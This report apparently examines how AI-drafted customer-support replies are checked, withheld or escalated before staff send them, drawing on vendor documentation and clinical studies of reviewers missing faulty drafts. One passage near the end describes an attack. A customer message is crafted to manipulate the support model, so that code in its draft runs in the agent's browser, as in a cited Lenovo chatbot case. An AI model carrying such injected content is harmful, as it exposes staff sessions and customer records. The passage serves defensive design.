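# Human-Reviewed AI Replies in Customer Support: What Agents Should See When an Answer Is Withheld or Escalated

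## How an AI-drafted reply reaches a customer

In human-reviewed AI replying, an AI system writes the answer to a customer's message and a member of the support staff checks, edits and sends it. Makers of help-desk software sell this under names such as "copilot" and "auto assist", often alongside a product that answers customers with no person involved. Both kinds of product run on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce prose on request. The model can produce fluent prose that is false, so companies put automatic checks between it and the customer. It is less settled how those checks should work when a person also reads the reply, and what that person should see when a check fails. Few published experiments come from support desks. The closest evidence is about clinicians who use AI drafts to answer patients' messages, and AI systems that pass uncertain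 cases to a person.

In customer support, "agent" can mean an employee or software, so this report uses separate terms. A *support agent* is the person who edits and sends a reply. The *AI system* is the software, whatever its vendor calls it. A *draft* is an unsent reply written by the AI system. The *gate* is the set of checks that determines whether an AI answer may go forward. On the *automatic path*, if an answer passes the gate, software sends it with no person involved. On the *human-gated path*, a support agent must approve or edit the draft before it goes out.

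### Three questions in one email

Suppose a customer of an online shop sends an email asking where her parcel is, whether she can still get a refund on an earlier order although the refund period has ended, and how to change her address. The AI system finds the parcel in the carrier's tracking data and the address instructions in a help article. The article it finds on refunds sets a limit of 30 days and doesn't mention late requests. The system nevertheless drafts a reply saying that the shop accepts late refunds for up to 45 days if the item is unopened, a rule that does not exist. All three answers are written in the same confident tone, so the wording doesn't show that the refund answer is unsupported.

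*A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale* (Warne, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes how reviewers at DoorDash, a delivery company, caught its support chatbot misreading data fields and "suggesting a non-existent policy". The engineers suspected that the model was receiving too many raw events and logs, so they replaced these with a structured summary of the case. Hallucinations (statements with no basis in the sources) fell by 90% in simulated conversations, and DoorDash reports that the result carried over to live traffic. Some invented policies still remain for a later check to catch.

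### From message to draft

A customer's email goes through several steps before any drafting begins. Intercom's *The Fin AI Engine™* describes these steps in one commercial AI system. The system first checks the message for things it should not answer, such as irrelevant questions and requests for confidential information. It then rewrites the message to improve the search results. Next, it looks for conditions that the company using it has set in advance. For example, a complaint may start a fixed procedure, and some questions have a ready-made answer.

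The next step is retrieval, in which the system searches the company's own material and adds what it finds to the model's input, so that the model writes from the shop's articles and records instead of from its training alone. Help articles can cover refunds and address changes, but the parcel's location needs a live lookup. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco et al., 2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank handles such lookups. Its engineers combine the carrier's tracking service and the internal order system in one tool, written in ordinary code, because a model that makes the two calls itself may make them in the wrong order or drop a result. The tool returns only the fields the model needs.

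The system can select the wrong help article before it drafts a reply. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the retrieval steps of a live customer-service system on 309 past queries. The right help entry was among the first 50 candidates for 96.76% of them, but the ranking model put it first for only 56.31%. Swapping the language model for a different one changed the accuracy of the final choice by less than one percentage point, so a better language model does little for a draft based on the wrong article.

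Once it has the evidence, the system can write an answer. The one that Wu and colleagues describe can also ask the customer a clarifying question or hand the conversation to a person. Ordinary code, outside the model's control, counts the clarifying questions and stops them at a limit. After launch, reviewers judged 89.52% of a sample of the new system's sessions accurate, compared with 79.00% for the system it replaced. These are the developers' own figures, and about one in ten of the new system's sampled sessions was still not judged accurate.

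### The gate and its four outcomes

The finished draft then goes through the gate. *Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early gate that DoorDash built for a chatbot that helps its delivery workers. The first check takes little compute and measures how closely the reply resembles passages in the help articles. If the resemblance is too weak, a second language model receives the reply, the articles and the conversation, and judges whether the reply is supported by the articles, fits the conversation and complies with company policy. DoorDash credits the gate with cutting hallucinations by 90% and potentially severe compliance problems by 99%. The first check would probably miss some small changes that make a reply wrong, because a sentence copied from the refund article with "30 days" changed to "45 days" would still resemble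 its source very closely.

A gate can return four outcomes:

- Pass: the answer goes forward as written.
- Pass with a warning: the answer goes forward with a flag that tells the support agent what to look at.
- Withhold: the gate stops the answer, which is then a *withheld answer*.
- Escalate: the case moves to a person, or to a person with more authority or expertise. This transfer is an *escalation*.

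Vendors have no common names for these. The warning is the least familiar of the four. NiCE, a maker of contact-centre software, has an example in public preview. Its email tool lists the topics in a customer's message, drafts a reply on the topics the support agent selects, and then flags any topic the draft doesn't address. It would catch a draft that skipped the refund question in the customer's email, but not one that stated the false 45-day rule, because a false answer still addresses the topic.

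For this email, the gate should pass the first and third answers and withhold the second, so it must check each answer separately. If it could only pass or withhold the whole message, it would either let the false rule through or stop the two sound answers too. A sound answer withheld by mistake is a *false withhold*. In every case, the gate returns a *gate result*, a structured record with a status, a reason, the draft if the gate allows it, and supporting details.

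### The automatic and the human-gated path

A single setting can determine whether an AI-drafted reply goes straight to the customer or is saved as a draft. Rep AI, whose system answers support emails for online shops, offers the options "Send answer immediately" and "Save as draft." In HubSpot's customer-management software, the two paths share a setup step. A company must set up the customer-facing AI system before its staff can get reply recommendations, but it doesn't have to make that system available to customers.

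Some companies want to sort messages between the paths. In *Create guardrails for Customer Agent on email channels*, a post on HubSpot's user forum, martechaa asks for rules that would let the system send some emails by itself, draft others for approval, and leave the rest alone. The argument is that an email is more formal than a chat message, and a banking customer may treat it as binding. This is one user's request, not evidence of what HubSpot's product does, but the concern applies to promises like the late refund.

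When a person must approve replies, the AI's draft appears where the support agent would otherwise type. Zendesk's *About auto assist* describes suggestions that replace the composer, the box for writing replies. The agent can edit, approve or dismiss a suggestion, which needs approval before it goes to the customer. But according to Zendesk's *Using auto assist to solve tickets*, some actions that an administrator has approved in advance, such as checking an order's status, may run automatically without the agent's approval.

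A support agent who reviews a draft can act on a warning before the customer sees the reply. When replies are sent automatically, nobody reads the warning first, so the company has to decide beforehand whether a reply with a warning should be sent or withheld.

### Withholding an answer and escalating a case

Withholding a reply means not sending it, and escalating a case means handing it to someone else. Software often does both at once, which makes them easy to confuse. Gorgias' *Customize how AI Agent hands over to your team*, a help page for online shops, describes an AI system that reviews its own draft before replying. If the draft is not accurate enough to send, the system withholds it and escalates the conversation to staff.

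Zendesk's product can withhold a suggested reply without escalating the case. It gives each suggestion a confidence score and hides those below a threshold. The case stays with the same support agent, who can still click to ask for a suggestion. Administrators can also tag certain cases so that suggestions appear even when they score below the threshold. Google Cloud's *Guardrails* separates withholding from escalation in its settings. Each check has its own outcome, which can be a fixed reply, a newly generated reply or a transfer, and only a transfer moves the conversation.

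A case can also be escalated before the AI system drafts a reply. Klaviyo's *How to configure escalation rules* covers triggers that software checks against the customer's message before it generates anything. *ShopEase (2026)*, a proposed design for a support system, also puts the escalation step before the response step. Gorgias lets a shop choose topics that always go to staff, even if the system has the knowledge to answer. A support agent who receives such a case should not assume that the AI system tried to answer and failed.

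A message can also get neither a draft nor a handover. Gorgias has a rule that makes its system ignore certain messages, such as those from particular addresses, and staff find them in a separate list.

The gate should withhold the refund answer to the customer's email whether or not the case needs escalating. If the support agent has the authority to grant a late refund, they can write the answer themselves. Otherwise, they have to escalate the case by passing the question to a supervisor.

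### Why a gate stops an answer

Most of the reasons vendors and engineers give for withholding or escalating an AI-drafted reply fall into eight categories. Some block a single reply, and others remove the AI system from the case.

- No support in the sources. The 45-day rule is of this kind. Intercom's system compares each reply with the company's help material before sending it.
- Forbidden topic. The company has reserved a subject for staff. Gorgias suggests billing disputes and legal inquiries.
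- Personal data. The answer would expose information to someone with no right to it. The risk is routine in support, because the system works on real records: Gupta and colleagues list balances, transactions and addresses.
- Harmful content. Google Cloud offers three levels of strictness for unsafe text, and a separate check for messages that try to manipulate the model. When the danger is in the customer's own message, silence is the wrong response. Gorgias always hands over conversations that mention self-harm or threats of violence.
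- Low confidence. A score falls below a threshold. Zendesk's score takes in whether the suggestion uses retrieved knowledge, addresses the precise issue and avoids invented information, so a low value does not by itself tell the support agent which of these went wrong.
- Action beyond the system's authority. The reply depends on something the AI system may not do alone. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, uses the cancellation of an order as its example: the software pauses before the cancellation and resumes when someone approves or rejects it.
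- A customer's request for a person. Gorgias hands over on an explicit request and gives shops no way to turn this off. Twilio, which sells communication software to developers, puts such requests first in its sample list of triggers, ahead of two failed attempts to solve the problem.
- Technical failure. A lookup times out or a service is down. Handovers can fail too, and Gorgias keeps a fixed error message for that event.

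A *reason code* is a fixed label for one of these reasons. Twilio's handoff tool passes a reason along with the case as free text, which staff can read but software cannot easily count. Separate codes matter most where the remedies differ. If the tracking service timed out, the support agent can try again in a minute. If the draft states a refund rule without a source, trying again will not produce a source and may well produce a different invented rule.

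### Four questions for the designer

If the shop uses the human-gated path, the designer must first decide whether the gate should check drafts that a support agent will also read. A second check can still be useful because reviewers miss errors, partly through *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The *miss rate* is the share of faulty drafts that a reviewer sends without correcting the fault. Some developers already check text that only staff will read. *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills (2026)* describes a system that writes step-by-step guidance for support agents and uses a script to enforce that every supporting quotation appears word for word in the cited article. The script ensures that the quotations are real, but not that the guidance follows from them.

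Deciding what to show the support agent is harder. The agent could see the 45-day sentence with a mark against it, an empty space, or a note that the refund answer has no source. Showing the marked sentence lets the agent send the customer a false rule with one click, and leaving an empty space hides the fact that the customer asked about refunds. An *override* is a support agent's decision to use or send text that the gate flagged or withheld, and the designer has to say when to allow it.

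An *escalation notice* is a message telling staff or the customer that a case has been transferred. Staff may get theirs as an *internal note*, which is text on the case that the customer cannot see. For email and text messages, Gorgias lets each shop choose whether to tell customers about the transfer. Notices written for the automatic path are poorly suited to the human-gated path. For example, when Intercom's system cannot answer safely, it tells the customer so and escalates to human support. On the human-gated path, a human support agent would read that message instead of the customer.

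The last question is *AI disclosure*, telling the customer that AI wrote or helped write the message. Zendesk says that customers "aren't aware of auto assist" and that a suggested reply goes out under the name of the support agent who approves it. In the shop's case, that name would appear under two answers from the AI system and a refund answer that the support agent wrote alone.

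## Why human review does not replace the gate

A support agent who reads each draft before it goes out knows the shop's rules and can open the customer's order and delete a false sentence. A company could therefore argue that drafts need no automatic gate, since it would repeat work that a person does better. Whether this holds depends mostly on how often reviewers notice faults. The argument also assumes that a faulty draft is harmless until someone sends it, which is wrong for some faults.

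### How often physicians missed faulty drafts

The most direct test of reviewers comes from medicine. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit AI-written drafts of replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts each had a serious fault, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists: a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a reply that missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one that mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis (a life-threatening complication of diabetes) for a stomach bug.

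Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians missed each fault, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, and only one corrected all four drafts. Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without any edits, so at least four others must have edited it and left the fault in. A support desk therefore can't treat an edit as proof that someone checked the facts. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that in a survey afterwards, 75% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were safe to use and 90% that they were trustworthy.

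This was a small simulation. The physicians all worked in one hospital system, the patients were fictitious, and four faults are too few to show which kinds people miss most. Biro and colleagues also had no comparison group of physicians who answered the same messages without AI. Some physicians might have overlooked the blood clot even when writing their own reply, so the results can't show how many misses the drafts caused. The missing comparison matters less for a decision about the gate than for a decision about whether to use AI at all, because the company needs to know how many faulty drafts get past a reviewer, whatever the reason.

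The miss rate could be lower in customer support, because checking a refund rule in a help article is easier than recognising a rare illness from a short message. It could also be higher if agents see faulty drafts less often than in the simulation, where more than a fifth of drafts were faulty. An agent who sees a faulty draft only once or twice a day has less reason to stay alert.

An earlier study, *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), involved six cancer specialists at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. In 2023 they first answered invented patient messages without AI, and then edited replies drafted by OpenAI's GPT-4 until the drafts were fit to send. Their own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160.

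The edited replies were also much closer in content to the drafts than to what the physicians had written alone. The drafts were less likely than the physicians' own replies to tell a patient to come in for an examination, and more likely to offer general education and self-care advice. Agreement between physicians, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.10 for their own replies to 0.52 for the edited ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have adopted the AI system's assessment of the case instead of using the draft to phrase their own.

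The same physicians judged that a draft, if sent unedited, risked severe harm in 11 of 156 ratings and death in one. Most of the harmful drafts got the urgency of the case wrong. Chen and colleagues did not count how many such faults survived editing, so their study gives no miss rate. In TechTarget's *Gen AI patient portal messages OK, but need human review*, Danielle Bitterman, who led the study, calls human review essential but says "it isn't a single solution".

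### Why careful people miss faults

Automation bias is the usual explanation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises work by Parasuraman and Manzey, who reviewed studies of automated aids in aviation, medicine and the military. They traced both complacency about a machine and uncritical adoption of its advice to how people divide limited attention. Someone with several tasks open gives less attention to the one that usually goes well. Biro and colleagues similarly suggest that their physicians may have been less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound.

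The bias produces two kinds of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes for clinical work. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. A support agent makes this error by approving the invented 45-day rule after reading the 30-day refund article. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine didn't prompt them to. If a draft skips the customer's refund question, the support agent may skip it too. Omissions are probably harder to catch by reading the draft, since it contains no false sentence.

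Experienced reviewers are less likely to be misled by wrong AI suggestions, but they still make many errors. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The product was simulated and wrong far more often than a company would tolerate, so these figures don't carry over to a support desk, but they make it unlikely that having senior staff check the replies would solve the problem. Fluent, confident prose may also strengthen the bias toward accepting AI suggestions,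 according to the paper, though none of the studies it covers tested this directly.

Clinicians who use such drafts in their daily work are more selective than the physicians in the simulation. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, several of them from live systems. In one, clinicians used 12% of about 21,000 drafts. In another, they used 17.5% and sent only 2.6% with few or no changes. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also reports that clinicians in live pilots seldom used the drafts and nearly always edited the ones they used.

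A faulty draft that nobody uses does no harm, so the miss rate in live use may well be lower than 70%. But these studies counted how often drafts were used and edited, not how many had faults. Clinicians complained about tone and relevance as well as accuracy, and someone who shortens a wordy draft has not necessarily checked it for errors. If support agents discard most drafts, the company also loses the time savings it bought the system for. As the drafts improve and agents come to rely on them, the protection from low use will shrink.

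### What support desks have measured

The best evidence from a support desk comes from a study of AI suggestions in live chat. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, gave 2,895 of 5,940 fairly new support agents an AI system that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Agents could send a suggestion with one click, edit it first or ignore it. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed four weeks of these chats from early 2024.

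A suggestion counted as a match if the problem it identified matched the category the support agent recorded at the end of the chat. The fifth of support agents with the lowest earlier customer ratings adopted 40.4% of the matching suggestions and 37.0% of the others. The top-rated fifth adopted 19.7% and 15.5%, respectively. On average, the lowest-rated group took 7.7 seconds to adopt or reject a suggestion, and the top-rated group took 6.4 seconds.

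A mismatch doesn't prove that the suggestion was wrong. The conversation may have moved on to another problem, or the support agent may have corrected the text before sending it. Ni and colleagues also think the top-rated group's service got worse because the tool disrupted how these support agents handled several chats at once, and they reject overreliance as the cause. Still, support agents were about as likely to use a mismatched suggestion as a matching one, and the top-rated group was no better at telling them apart. In six to eight seconds, a support agent can read two lines of text but can rarely open a policy and compare.

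*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a later Alibaba experiment that gave the AI system more of the work. The experiment studied 647 workers in August 2024, when the AI system handled standard chats and staff could intervene. The paper reports shorter chats but substantially lower customer ratings for the chats the AI system was eligible to handle. The presence of staff did not prevent that drop, although a low rating can reflect many things besides a false answer. Neither experiment provides a miss rate for support agents, so a company has to measure its own.

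### Comparing the three paths

We can calculate how good human review would have to be to replace the gate. Let *e* be the share of drafts that contain a fault, *c* the share of faulty drafts that the gate catches, and *m* the reviewer's miss rate.

Suppose the AI system writes a faulty reply in a share *e* of messages, the gate catches a share *c* of those faults, and a support agent reviewing drafts misses a share *m*. If replies that pass the gate are sent automatically, customers receive a faulty reply in *e*(1 − *c*) of messages. If a support agent reviews drafts with no gate, the share is *em*. If a draft must pass the gate and then the support agent, it is *e*(1 − *c*)*m*, provided the agent misses the same share of faults with the gate as without it.

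If 4% of drafts are faulty, the AI system writes 40 faulty drafts for every 1,000 messages. If the gate catches 75% of those, it lets 10 through on its own. A support agent alone lets 28 through, assuming the agent misses 70%, the midpoint of the 65% to 75% that Biro and colleagues found for single faults. The gate and the agent together let 7 through. The last column of the table shows the result for a much better reviewer, who misses only 20%.

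| Path | Share of messages with a faulty reply | Per 1,000 if *m* = 70% | Per 1,000 if *m* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate, then automatic sending | *e*(1 − *c*) | 10 | 10 |
| Human review without a gate | *em* | 28 | 8 |
| Gate, then human review | *e*(1 − *c*)*m* | 7 | 2 |

Ungated review beats the gated automatic path only if *em* is smaller than *e*(1 − *c*), so the reviewer's miss rate, *m*, must be lower than the gate's, 1 − *c*. If the gate catches 75% of faults, the reviewer must miss fewer than 25%. A reviewer who misses 70% beats only a gate that catches less than 30%. Because the fault rate *e* cancels out, a better drafting model reduces faulty replies on every path without changing which path is safest.

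The assumed values are plausible, but a given company's may differ a lot. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) reports error rates for an AI system that answers customers' questions about a referral programme at T-Tech, a technology company. Expert reviewers found critical errors in 0.7% of one sample of the system's answers and some error in 9.3% of another. The assumed 4% lies between these figures. The assumed catch rate of 75% is lower than the 90% cut in hallucinations that DoorDash credits to its gate. This arithmetic also counts all faults equally, although a wrong refund rule does more harm than a wrong link.

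### When the gate and the reviewer miss the same faults

The figure of 7 depends on the support agent catching three of the ten faulty drafts that get past the gate, which may be too hopeful. Suppose the shop has cut its refund period from 30 days to 14, but nobody has updated the help article. A draft that promises 30 days agrees with the article, so a gate that compares drafts with articles passes it. A support agent who checks the same article will approve it too. If all ten remaining faults are of this kind, all ten reach customers despite the review.

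The overlap can also help the company. A short script that compares drug names with a list would catch a misspelling that most of the physicians missed. A person may recognise from a customer's earlier messages that a well-sourced answer addresses the wrong order. In the best case, the 30 faulty drafts that the gate stops include all 28 that the support agent would miss, so no faulty reply goes out. The same values of *e*, *c* and *m* can therefore give anywhere from 0 to 10 faulty replies, compared with 28 without a gate.

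A gate adds no protection if it catches only what the support agent would have caught anyway. For instance, a weak gate might stop eight of the 40 faulty drafts, all eight so plainly wrong that any reader would have deleted them. The support agent would let 28 through with or without the gate. Checks help more when they target faults that people tend to overlook, such as a changed number in an otherwise correct sentence.

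The gate could also make the support agent less careful. After it removes 30 of the 40 faulty drafts, only about 1% of the drafts the agent sees are faulty, compared with 4% before. If people relax as a system becomes more reliable, the agent's miss rate will rise. But an agent who stopped checking altogether would let through the 10 remaining faulty replies, the same number that the gated automatic path lets through.

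### Errors in the replies people write

When an answer is withheld, a person has to write the reply, and people make mistakes too. The arithmetic so far does not include those mistakes, because it counts every withheld answer as a fault avoided.

The gate also withholds some sound drafts. If it withholds 5% of the 960 sound drafts, or 48, as well as the 30 faulty ones it catches, people must write 78 replies. If a share *h* of those replies is faulty, they add *h*[*ec* + *f*(1 − *e*)] faulty replies per message, where *f* is the share of sound drafts withheld. Assuming *h* is 2%, this adds 1.6 faulty replies per 1,000 messages. The total rises from 7 to 8.6 on the human-gated path, and from 10 to 11.6 on the automatic path if staff answer the withheld questions there too.

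For ungated review to catch up, people would have to make a mistake in 21 of the 78 replies (27%). That would be a very high rate for a trained team, although not impossible for a subject the company has documented badly. A support agent can also spoil a sound draft while editing it. Those mistakes occur with or without a gate, so they count against human review when the company compares it with automatic sending.

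There is little evidence on how often support staff give wrong answers. Stoianov and colleagues checked 8,680 factual claims from 2,760 replies by human staff and could verify 74.8% of them in the company's knowledge base and system records. The other quarter were unverified but not necessarily wrong. About half of the unresolved claims concerned customer records that were missing or incomplete in the researchers' data, though the staff may have seen the full records. A gate that applied the same test to human replies would stop many correct ones.

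### The support agent's screen is a destination

Human review can only catch a fault that does its harm after the review. Some faults do harm as soon as the draft appears.

Personal data is the clearest case, because an AI system may have wider access to company records than the support agent who reads its drafts. If a junior support agent may see orders but not payment details, the AI system could still retrieve a customer's bank account number and put it in the draft. Deleting the number keeps it out of the email, but the support agent has already read it. If the number belongs to a different customer, the company has disclosed one person's data to an employee with no reason to see it. Human staff can also have access that the AI system lacks, as at T-Tech, where only they may see some records. The gate therefore has to check each draft against the rights of the particular support agent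 who will see it, as well as those of the customer.

Hostile content can also reach the support agent's software through a draft. A customer's message may contain text written to manipulate the model, and the model may repeat part of it in its reply. If the help-desk program displays the draft as a web page instead of plain text, code hidden in the draft can run in the support agent's browser, where the agent is logged in to customer records. In 2025, security researchers showed that a crafted message to Lenovo's support chatbot could expose its support agents' login sessions (Fisher, 2025, *Lenovo's Customer Service AI Chatbot Got Tricked Into Revealing Sensitive Information*).

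For faults like these, even a support agent who catches every error sees the draft too late. The company has to check for personal data and hostile content before it displays anything, and the help-desk software should show drafts in a form that cannot run code. The same applies to anything displayed beside the draft, such as quoted passages from the customer's message.

### Who answers for a false reply

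A support agent's approval also leaves the company responsible to the customer, though the company might hope it moves responsibility away from the AI system and its makers. The case lawyers and support managers cite most often is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal about a chatbot that invented a refund rule.

Jake Moffatt booked flights with Air Canada in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot said that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date on the ticket. But according to a page on the same website, which the chatbot linked to, the airline did not grant the fare after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the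 company responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt received 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

Nobody reviewed the chatbot's answers, so the decision doesn't settle how much care a company must take when a person approves each reply. The duty the tribunal applied covers a company's representations in general, and an email sent under an employee's name is at least as clearly the company's statement as a chatbot's answer is. Having a reviewer would probably help a company show that it took care, but it would help less if the company knew that its reviewers missed most faults, gave them a few seconds for each draft, and had switched off a check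 that it ran on its automatic replies.

Moffatt had also spoken to an airline employee by phone before the trip. The employee gave an approximate price for the bereavement fare, but the tribunal saw no evidence that they discussed whether a passenger could apply for it after travelling. Nothing alerted the employee to the false rule.

### The cost of the gate and the value of judgement

Support managers have a fair complaint about false withholds. In the example above, the gate withholds 48 sound drafts per 1,000 messages, and agents have to write those replies themselves. If writing a reply takes three minutes longer than editing a draft, which is another assumption, the gate adds 144 minutes of work. It also reduces the number of faulty drafts that reach customers from 28 to 7, so avoiding each one takes about seven minutes. That time is well spent on stopping a false refund promise, but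 a company should not set the gate to stop clumsy sentences, which do too little harm to justify it.

Agents may also lose less time without a draft than the company expects. Researchers at Dartmouth College compared AI drafts with physicians' real replies, using 146,000 conversations with patients, and concluded that physicians may spend longer editing the drafts than they would spend writing (Dartmouth, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026). In one of the live studies that Hu and colleagues reviewed, physicians with access to drafts took longer to read messages and did not reply any faster. The cancer specialists in Boston, by contrast, felt that the drafts made them more efficient in 77% of cases. In customer support, Ni and colleagues found that access to the AI system shortened chats by an average of 5.7 seconds, counting the chats in which the agent ignored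 it.

The other complaint is that the gate treats a trained employee like a customer. A customer who reads that the shop accepts late refunds for 45 days can't know that the AI system made the rule up. A support agent can look for the rule, see that it doesn't exist, and ask a supervisor whether the shop will make an exception. An unsupported draft could therefore still be useful to the agent, as long as it's clearly marked as having no source.

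This is a good reason to let the gate's result have different consequences on the two paths, but the checks should still run on both. The support agent can judge the 45-day rule only if something draws their attention to it, and the gate has already detected that no article supports it. On the automatic path, the company should withhold the refund answer. On the human-gated path, it could show the support agent the same finding as a warning and let them decide what to write. If the draft contains another customer's bank details, the gate should stop it on both paths.

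## Running one gate and passing its result to the editor

If both paths need the same checks but treat the findings differently, it makes sense to split the work between the gate and the help-desk software. The gate checks each answer and records what it found, and the software uses that record to send, show or hide the answer according to the path. This can fail if a draft reaches the support agent without passing through the gate, or if the gate stops a draft but its finding never reaches the screen.

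### Where the gate belongs

The gate should run as soon as the AI system has written an answer, before any software decides whether to send it or save it as a draft. A company that attaches its checks to the sending step will check only the replies it sends automatically.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes a design for email support that scores each generated answer. Answers that score at least 80 go to the customer automatically, and cases with lower scores go to a staff queue. There, a separate component called Amazon Q in Connect generates a draft for the support agent. A check attached only to the scored answer would not examine that draft, even though the low score suggests the AI system is more likely to be wrong about this case.

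Drafts can also get round a gate in less obvious ways:

- A support agent asks for a draft. According to BrandBastion's *Agent+ FAQs*, the company's software for answering social media comments checks the replies that its workflows generate, but not those that staff request with a "Generate" button.
- The text arrives in pieces. MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, offers a gate that doesn't check streamed responses, which appear bit by bit as the model writes them.
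- Several AI components work in a chain. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for developers, runs its output checks only on the component that produces the final output. If the help desk displays text from an earlier component, nothing has checked it.
- Software calls the model directly. Redpanda's *Review Blocked Requests* warns that the company's gate, which sits between applications and models, can't check requests that go straight to the model's provider.
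- A support agent has the AI system rewrite a draft. A button that shortens or translates a reply produces new text after the gate has passed the old one, and a shortened refund answer may lose its conditions.

Engineers could add the gate to each of these routes, but they would have to remember to do it again whenever someone adds a button. It is safer for the reply box to reject any AI-written text that lacks a gate result for that exact text. The gate can include a fingerprint in its result, a short code computed from the text that changes if the text changes. The help-desk software compares this with the draft's fingerprint before displaying the draft. If the engineers forget a route, its drafts won't appear, so someone will soon notice.

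### What each reason should lead to

The table assigns one status to each of the usual reasons and proposes a consequence on each path, based on when the fault causes harm and whether a support agent can fix it. "Hide" means that the answer's text doesn't appear, but the support agent is still told that the gate stopped it and why.

| Reason | Status | Automatic path | Human-gated path |
|---|---|---|---|
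| No fault found | Pass | Send | Show |
| Low confidence | Pass with a warning | Hide and escalate | Show with a warning |
| No support in the sources | Withhold | Hide and escalate | Hide, and name the question that lacks a source |
| Personal data | Withhold | Hide and escalate | Hide, and name only the type of data |
| Harmful content in the draft | Withhold | Hide and escalate | Hide, and name the category |
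| Action beyond the system's authority | Withhold | Hide and escalate for approval | Hide until someone with authority approves the action |
| Technical failure | Withhold | Hide, retry, then escalate | Hide, and offer a retry |
| Forbidden topic | Escalate | Escalate to the responsible team | Escalate, unless the support agent is on that team |
| Customer mentions self-harm or makes a threat | Escalate | Escalate at once | Escalate at once to trained staff |
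| Customer asks for a person | Escalate | Escalate | Hide, so that the support agent answers without a draft |

The human-gated path shows the draft straight away only when the fault is low confidence. A low score can mean several things, and many low-scoring drafts are probably sound. A missing source is more specific, and reviewers who trust a fluent draft may well overlook it, so the table hides the 45-day refund rule. Whether the support agent may then open the hidden text is a separate decision.

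If an answer has several faults, the gate should record them all and the software should apply the strictest consequence. For example, a draft that scores badly and also contains another customer's bank details must stay hidden. A case that the automatic path escalates usually goes to a support agent, and the last column then applies. That agent needs the same record of the gate's findings as an agent who has handled the case from the start.

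### When a block message lands in the reply box

A gate that stops an answer has to return something in its place, and some gates return an ordinary sentence in the field that would have held the answer. Every sample configuration in AWS's *Use AI Guardrails for Amazon Q in Connect* sets that sentence to "Blocked output text by guardrail". A company can choose other wording but can't leave the field blank, because AWS's *AIGuardrailData* requires 1 to 500 characters.

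In a chat with a customer, a substitute sentence is reasonable because the customer has to see something, but on the human-gated path it can cause a *placeholder fault*. The help-desk software copies the block message into the reply box, where the support agent expects a draft. An agent with several cases open may click "send" without reading it, or an automatic step may send it. A customer who asked about a refund then gets an email under an employee's name that reads "Blocked output text by guardrail".

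AWS's *Amazon Connect now provides generative AI-powered email conversation overviews and suggested responses* (2025) announced that Amazon Connect, its contact-centre product, generates email replies for support agents. The guide to the checks shows a block message on a customer's screen, not in a reply box, so it doesn't prove that Amazon Connect has this fault. A company can find out by making the gate block a test email and looking at what appears.

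In a support agent's reply box, a polite block message is more dangerous than a crude one because it is easier to mistake for a genuine draft. In an example from Boomi's *Creating guardrails*, the block message is an apology and an explanation that the AI system can only provide order status and contact information. The same message appears whatever the reason for the block, so that nobody can work out which word or phrase triggered it. That is sensible for a public chatbot that strangers may be probing, but a support agent might well send the message to a customer, who would conclude that the shop refuses to discuss refunds.

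Programmers call this kind of signal an in-band error indicator because the error report travels in the same channel as the data. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University advises C programmers to avoid it. SEI rates the risk as low, partly because it is hard to quantify, but warns that the consequences can be more severe if programmers don't check for the error. At a help desk, the last check may be a busy person glancing at the message.

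### Flags and exceptions

A gate can avoid the fault by reporting the block separately from the text. *Use Bedrock Guardrails with the /messages and /prompt endpoints*, from the business software company Infor, documents a response that does this only in part. The content field contains the sentence "Blocked due to policy violation.", and a separate object records that a check intervened and that the category was violence. Software can keep the sentence out of the reply box by reading the object, but will still paste it in if it reads only the content field. The response also has a "warnings" list, which is empty in Infor's example.

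The separate object in Infor's example also shows that the user's message triggered the check, because it marks the input as flagged and the output as not flagged. A customer who reports that a delivery driver threatened her could trigger the same category. The support agent needs to know that the customer's message was flagged, not a violent draft, because the customer needs an urgent answer.

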